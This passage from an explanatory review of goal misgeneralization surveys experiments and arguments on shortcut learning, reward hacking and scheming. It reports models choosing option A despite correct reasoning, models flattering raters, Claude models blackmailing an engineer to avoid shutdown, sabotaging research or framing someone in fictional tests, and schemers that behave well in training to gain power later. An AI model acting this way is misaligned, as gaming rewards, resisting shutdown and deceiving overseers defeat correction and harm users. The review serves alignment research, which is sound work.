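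| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

A few counterexamples are therefore not always enough, although 2% had been enough to prevent most failures in CoinRun.

The regret-based methods store levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. The simpler method only reuses levels already drawn from the training mix, while a more advanced method also makes small random edits to them. Both generally increased the share of distinguishing levels that the agent trained on. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the levels in the original training mix were distinguishing.

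The quality of the regret estimate made a large difference. With exact values for the best possible reward, the editing method worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Without a way to solve each level, it had to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had ever achieved there. If the agent has never done well in a level, this estimate is too low and the regret looks small. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests.

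Minimax-regret training resembles group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, but it does not need group labels. It also avoids favouring impossible levels, which choosing the levels with the lowest reward might do, because regret is zero in a level where no agent could have done better.

The method assumes that designers can create distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Designers who have not thought of a situation may also have specified the wrong reward for it. When the original mix contains no distinguishing levels, the method works only if its edits can create them. Reweighting the training pictures in Spawrious has a similar limit.

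### Paired cues in GPT-2

Language models provide a closer comparison with the experiments on classifiers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They rewarded the model for positive text if the prompt contained the core cue and for negative text if it did not. Every prompt with the core cue also contained a shortcut cue, and only counterexamples contained the shortcut alone. They measured relative extractability as Lovering and colleagues did, so a value above 1 means that the core cue is easier to extract than the shortcut.

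Models trained without counterexamples earned more reward on prompts with only one of the cues when the core cue was relatively easy to extract from the pretrained network. They therefore tended to follow whichever cue was easier to extract. When the core cue was harder, they needed counterexamples to stop following the shortcut.

| Core cue | Shortcut cue | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed for high reward on shortcut-only prompts |
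|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

In the other three tasks, the core cue was easier than the shortcut, and the models earned high reward on shortcut-only prompts without any counterexamples.

The 50% figure does not show that the model had learned to count spaces, because a model can answer every shortcut-only prompt correctly by always writing negative text. When half the training prompts are these counterexamples and another quarter contain neither cue, this strategy is right 75% of the time. The model's reward fell sharply on prompts with both cues, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to behave as if the core cue was never present.

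Prompts with only the core cue are a better test of whether a model has learned to use it. On these prompts, more counterexamples helped in the task with ratings, but in most of the other tasks with a hard core cue, the models did not learn to follow it.

The experiments cover only two sizes of GPT-2 and one pair of cues at a time, and the researchers measured extractability only in the smaller model. They also excluded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither cue, because they took this as a sign of failed training. The results may therefore not apply when reinforcement learning is unstable.

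These experiments also leave out most of the differences between agents and classifiers. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the model's outputs do not change which prompts it receives, and every response gets a score. The experiments show that extractability matters under reinforcement learning, but not that it predicts which goal an agent will pursue over a long series of actions.

### When the right answer is always A

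Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train ten newer language models on school mathematics problems turned into multiple-choice questions. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Option A was the correct answer to all 1,266 training questions, so choosing A was a shortcut that always worked in training. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled. The test had 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

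Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got about 26% of the test questions right, which is close to guessing, compared with about 67% for the control version. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time.

The order of training may have favoured the shortcut. In the first stage, models had to answer with a single letter and could not write out any working, so the position of the answer was much easier to use than the mathematics. Until the last stage, they did not write their reasoning before choosing an option.

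Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but chose A, which was $3. The table shows how often another language model judged that the reasoning supported the correct answer while the chosen option was wrong. The last column is for models trained for 200 more steps with shuffled options.

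| Model | Shuffled options | Answer always A | After further training with shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave a lower figure, 19.3%, for Qwen2.5-3B when the answer was always A. By either measure, some models could still solve problems but did not use the result. This resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks can represent a core cue but give it too little weight. It also meets Shah, Varma and colleagues' condition that a model must still be capable of the intended task.

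The preference for A sometimes carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time after training with the answer always at A, compared with 24% to 32% for the controls. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. The model had therefore learned to prefer a position rather than violence. This test used only one question, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose the harmful option.

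Further training with shuffled options repaired some models much better than others, and did not always help beyond mathematics. Two of the three retrained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. On the question about killing, the model still chose the harmful option in 70% of samples when that option was A. Mishra and colleagues tested only a shortcut with no counterexamples, so their results do not show whether moving the answer in 1% or 5% of the original training questions would have prevented the problem.

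## What the evidence supports in arguments about misgeneralized goals

A model that always chooses option A has learned a proxy that shuffled questions would have exposed. Some researchers expect more capable AI systems to learn proxies for more important goals, and their argument has the same structure as the claim that simple cues suppress complex ones:

1. The training data fit both the intended goal and a proxy.
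2. Training favours the simpler of two goals that fit.
3. The proxy is simpler.
4. So the system will pursue the proxy when the two come apart.

The most debated version concerns scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Doing well in training could serve almost any long-term goal, so many goals, including very simple ones, could lead a model to scheme. Carlsmith gives "a schemer can have a simpler goal, and SGD is selecting for simplicity" as an example of this reasoning, but he has doubts about it.

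*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* addresses the first premise more generally. Researchers have predicted that powerful AIs will pursue reward, follow a collection of context-dependent habits, or have almost arbitrary long-term goals, and any of these could produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

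### How often training leaves the goal open

The clearest cases of suppression, MNIST-CIFAR and CoinRun, have no counterexamples in their training data, while Waterbirds and CelebA have some. None of these studies measures how often a large language model's training data lack any example that separates a given proxy from the intended goal.

The answer must depend on the proxy. "Choose option A" fails on any ordinary set of questions, but a proxy that differs from the intended goal only in situations absent from training never fails during training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a gap of this kind in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Most of the data used to make the models helpful and harmless consisted of chats in which they had no tools. In fictional tests where they could act by themselves, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer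 to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute this largely to the gap.

Training can also include examples that separate the intended goal from a proxy, but reward the wrong behaviour in them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the developers' true objective. For example, if raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt correct one, their comparison trains the model to please the rater rather than help the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The proxy fits such rewards better than the intended goal does, so we don't need a preference for simplicity to explain the result.

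Developers can add counterexamples on purpose. Carlsmith imagines a model that should collect gold coins during an episode, the period over which training rewards the results of its actions. Suppose it has instead learned to maximize its coins over all time. Developers could offer it a chance to give up coins now for more later, and train it to decline.

This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Carlsmith lists several obstacles. Developers may not think of every proxy and may not know when the model has gained this understanding. A model pretrained on text may be close to it from the start. The unwanted goal could also form after the model gains this understanding.

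A model that understands its situation could refuse the trade because accepting would lead training to change its goal. It would then behave the same as a model with the intended goal, however varied the training data. The image classifiers and game agents in the suppression experiments had no such understanding, so their results do not test this possibility.

### Three meanings of "simpler"

The claim that training favours the simpler goal has different support depending on what "simpler" means.

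| Meaning | How to measure it | Evidence that it predicts what a network uses |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler function of the raw input | Number of slabs, size of a parity, area in an image | Strong for networks trained from random weights on constructed data, weaker after pretraining |
| Easier to learn from a pretrained network | Bits needed to learn each cue in fine-tuning | Moderate to strong correlations in Lovering and colleagues' four pretrained language models |
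| A shorter description | Length of the shortest program or sentence | No direct test with competing goals in these experiments |

Arguments about advanced AI often use the last meaning, which has the least experimental support. The length of an English phrase is a particularly poor guide to what an agent has to learn. "Go right" and "get coin" are equally short, but an agent that follows the second has to learn to recognise a coin.

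In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of simplicity, the length of a program that does what the network does and the number of weights the network uses to do it. He warns against a third sense, in which a "simpler" goal is just one that was more probable to begin with. Under that definition, the claim that simpler goals are more likely is trivially true and can't be used to predict which goal a network will learn.

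Carlsmith also estimates how many weights a model could save by having a simpler goal. A schemer still needs concepts such as honesty and helpfulness to do well in training, so adopting a different goal would not save the weights that represent them. It could save weights only in specifying which existing concept guides its behaviour. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals, a label that picks out one of them needs at most 50 bits. If each bit takes one weight, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 weights, which is negligible in a model with a trillion.

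How much a goal gains from being simpler depends on how training selects for simplicity. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for earning more reward, the advantage looks tiny. But training might also favor simple solutions directly. If every extra bit halved a solution's probability, a 50-bit advantage would make one goal about $10^{15}$ times as likely as another.

Counterexamples could overcome even the larger advantage. In Marty and colleagues' compression account, a proxy that is wrong in 5% of examples leaves 0.29 bits per label unexplained. If the intended goal explains every label but takes 50 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 175 examples. At a 1% error rate, this takes about 620 examples, and with no counterexamples it never happens. On this account, the presence of counterexamples matters far more than the exact difference in simplicity,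 although the noisy slab experiments showed that real networks do not always behave like ideal compressors.

A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, to work out that doing well in training serves its goal and to keep checking whether the time has come to act differently. Among arguments based on models' final properties, Carlsmith treats this as the main one against expecting schemers, and thinks the disadvantage probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

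He also doubts one consequence of the simplicity argument. If training selected very strongly for simple long-term goals, and maximising hydrogen were the simplest one available, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead. In the experiments, networks learned proxies closely tied to their training, such as a digit, a background or the end of a level. This supports his doubt only weakly, because none of those networks could have earned high reward by scheming for an unrelated goal.

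### The dispute over counting goals

Another argument for scheming is based on the number of possible goals instead of their simplicity. Many more goals could motivate a schemer than could motivate a model that does well in training for other reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith rejects this strict form. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that is little evidence about where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith takes more seriously a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

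Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training problems. Almost all of these functions fail on the remaining problems, yet networks learn to add.

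Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent them does not explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data while doing badly on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on the test data. Ordinary training passed close to many such solutions but still reached 98.5% test accuracy.

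Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. They also object to treating a goal as a separate part of an AI that training could fill with almost anything. They see a goal as a way of describing patterns in behaviour that come from the training data.

Belrose and Pope offer two reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They put the probability that future systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

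According to one reply below the essay, a proper count should cover settings of the weights rather than functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them predicts that networks will generalise. According to another reply, counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and there are many ways to fill in the missing part.

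The second reply adds that a capable enough schemer could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, but accepts that the agents in CoinRun were far from capable of this. Another participant used CoinRun as evidence against simple counting, because a few training levels with a moved coin mostly corrected the agents' behaviour, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fit those levels.

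*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) restates the objection with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are dangerous depends on how we describe the possibilities. The essay recommends studying the process that selects the goals.

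The suppression experiments study which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. Their results support Belrose and Pope's objection to counting all such rules as equally likely. The choice of rule was not random, and experimenters could often predict which cue a network would rely on from how large the cue was or how quickly a network learned it.

But the comparison with overfitting mainly concerns new data of the same kind as the training data. A network can generalise very well to such data and still learn the wrong cue, as networks did on MNIST-CIFAR. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that training performance predicts performance on somewhat different data. Even so, their claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want" is too strong for networks that do well on Waterbirds on average but badly on their worst group.

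The experiments cannot support an estimate as low as 0.1% either. They show which cues fairly simple systems learn, and none of those systems could scheme.

### What narrow fine-tuning teaches

Two studies of fine-tuned language models provide evidence about which rule a model learns when several rules fit its training data. If every training example is a harmful answer to a medical question, for instance, both "give harmful medical advice" and "give harmful advice" fit the data.

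In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far behaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads to other subjects. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families. Some training sets contained unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, and others contained flattering, overly agreeable answers to legal or medical questions. The researchers then used another language model to assess how often the fine-tuned models showed the same behaviour on the training subject and on others, such as cooking or cybersecurity.

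Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The slope $\beta$ shows how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. When the researchers updated all layers, the lines explained at least 90% of the variation in 14 pairs of subjects. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate for unsafe advice, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67, than for flattery, at 0.94.

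Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so the behaviour spread less only when the model learned it less. Updating only three layers at a time changed the slope more. Updating the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, and updating the last three gave 0.37.

Suppose that both kinds of training give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 10% of the time when half the medical answers are unsafe. When 90% of the medical answers are unsafe, the do-it-yourself rate is 32% with the steeper slope and 21% with the shallower one. Updating the last layers gave a shallower slope than updating the first in 48 of 50 comparisons of unsafe advice. Flattery spread to other subjects at about the same rate as on the training subject, whichever set of layers was updated.

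These results count against the idea that a written description determines which rule training favours. The descriptions of the narrow and broad rules stayed the same, yet how far the behaviour spread depended on which layers could learn. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary two competing cues or measure beforehand how easy each rule was to learn. The broad rule may have been easier for some models, or updates to early layers may affect more of what a model does.

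Kutasov and colleagues instead tried to make good behaviour spread. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different data and measured how often it took the harmful option, averaged over the three tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of harmful action |
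|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals in such scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them an extra instruction, such as to act openly and within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant declined the harmful option in both sets of refusals, so the large difference must come from something other than the action it took.

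The advice data resembled the tests much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on it still matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did best overall on a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced misaligned behaviour on such audits.

The result may depend more on how many rules fit the data than on a preference for simple rules. A narrow rule such as "refuse in this kind of scenario" predicts the refusals but not the reasons the assistant gives. Adding reasons therefore makes the narrow rule fit worse, while a rule based on ethical principles explains both the refusals and the reasons. The reasons may also have made those principles easier for the model to use.

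The study can't separate these explanations, because the training sets differed in several ways. The most controlled comparison left out one step in making the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful action was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting clearly mattered, but it could have changed the quality, detail and tone of the answers as well as the principles they expressed.

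### Pleasing a rater or helping a user

The premise that the proxy is simpler than the intended goal can't be true of every proxy and model. An assistant trained on human ratings could learn the intended goal of helping the user or the proxy of pleasing the rater. Both are complicated functions of raw text, but a pretrained model may already represent much of what each requires.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe how either helpfulness or a misgeneralized goal could be the simpler fit to the ratings. If ratings are nearly always right, a model that has a good concept of helpfulness might treat the mistakes as exceptions. If raters often make the same kind of mistake, a simple rule such as agreeing with the user can explain many of the ratings.

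Systematic rating errors can take fewer bits to describe than random ones. Suppose raters choose the worse of two answers in 3% of 10,000 comparisons. If those mistakes are random, recording them takes about 1,900 bits, and no rule about the raters can shorten the record. But a short rule can explain all the mistakes if raters make one whenever one answer is flattering. That rule is short only for a model that already recognises flattery, so pretraining can make both the proxy and the intended goal easier to learn.

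Some evidence suggests that pretraining can favour the intended goal. Harris and colleagues cite research by Burns and colleagues (2023) in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors. The strong models recovered more of the right answers if they first had unsupervised training related to the task. But Gupta and colleagues found that base models already tended to follow misleading hints from users before any assistant training.

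Harris and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when reward barely distinguishes the two goals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing with the user, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the answer was right, agreeing earned at least 1 and disagreeing earned nothing.

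If $s$ was spread evenly over that range, its average was 1, so a model that did not know $s$ would get the same average reward by always agreeing as by always answering truthfully. Training without information about $s$ therefore favored neither strategy, and the model's false-positive rate (how often it endorsed wrong answers) barely changed, from 47.4% before training to 47.9% after.

Kutasov and colleagues changed such a starting point directly. They believe that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation.

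They then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, before ordinary fine-tuning. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This resembles the test that Lovering and colleagues proposed. But nobody measured how easy the competing goals were before and after this training, so the lower rate does not show that the intended goal had become the simpler one.

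### A missing goal and an unused one

Even if the proxy is simpler, the conclusion that a system "will pursue the proxy" is often too strong. Networks trained on Waterbirds and Spawrious relied partly on each cue, and Brown and Young's agents seemed to have goals that combined several features. A system might therefore follow the intended goal in most conflicts and the proxy in the rest.

When a system follows the proxy, the remedy depends on whether it also represents the intended goal. Refitting the last layer corrected most of the errors on CelebA, but it could not have helped the small networks that never computed the XOR cue. An AI system that represents the intended goal but does not act on it might need only a modest number of examples in which the proxy fails. Otherwise, training would have to teach the goal itself.

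Language models often seem to represent information that their output doesn't reflect. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. Researchers who study this problem contrast a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

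The addition experiment also tested whether a model could answer using knowledge it had previously left unused. In one version, each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which gave the model information about the value of $s$. At test time, the prompt described a kind of strict evaluator that never appeared in training.

| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
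|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled between prompts | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six of nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to adjust its answers to the evaluator, and in the other three it kept agreeing too readily. The successful runs show that the model could judge the sums without training under a strict evaluator. But its training did include some examples, those with $s$ below 1, in which truthful answers earned more reward than agreement.

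A model that represents the intended goal may still be hard to repair, as Mishra and colleagues found when they retrained models with shuffled answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in Kutasov and colleagues' tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. However, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. A repair can therefore look complete if it is tested only on situations similar to the examples used to make it.

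Kutasov and colleagues also found that, after training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of the intended values without fully applying it to itself.

The distinction between a missing and an unused goal would help little with a schemer. A schemer would have to represent the intended goal well and act on it throughout training, so both a probe and its training behaviour could look reassuring. Examples in which the proxy fails would not correct it either, because it would already answer them as intended, leaving no error for training to reduce.
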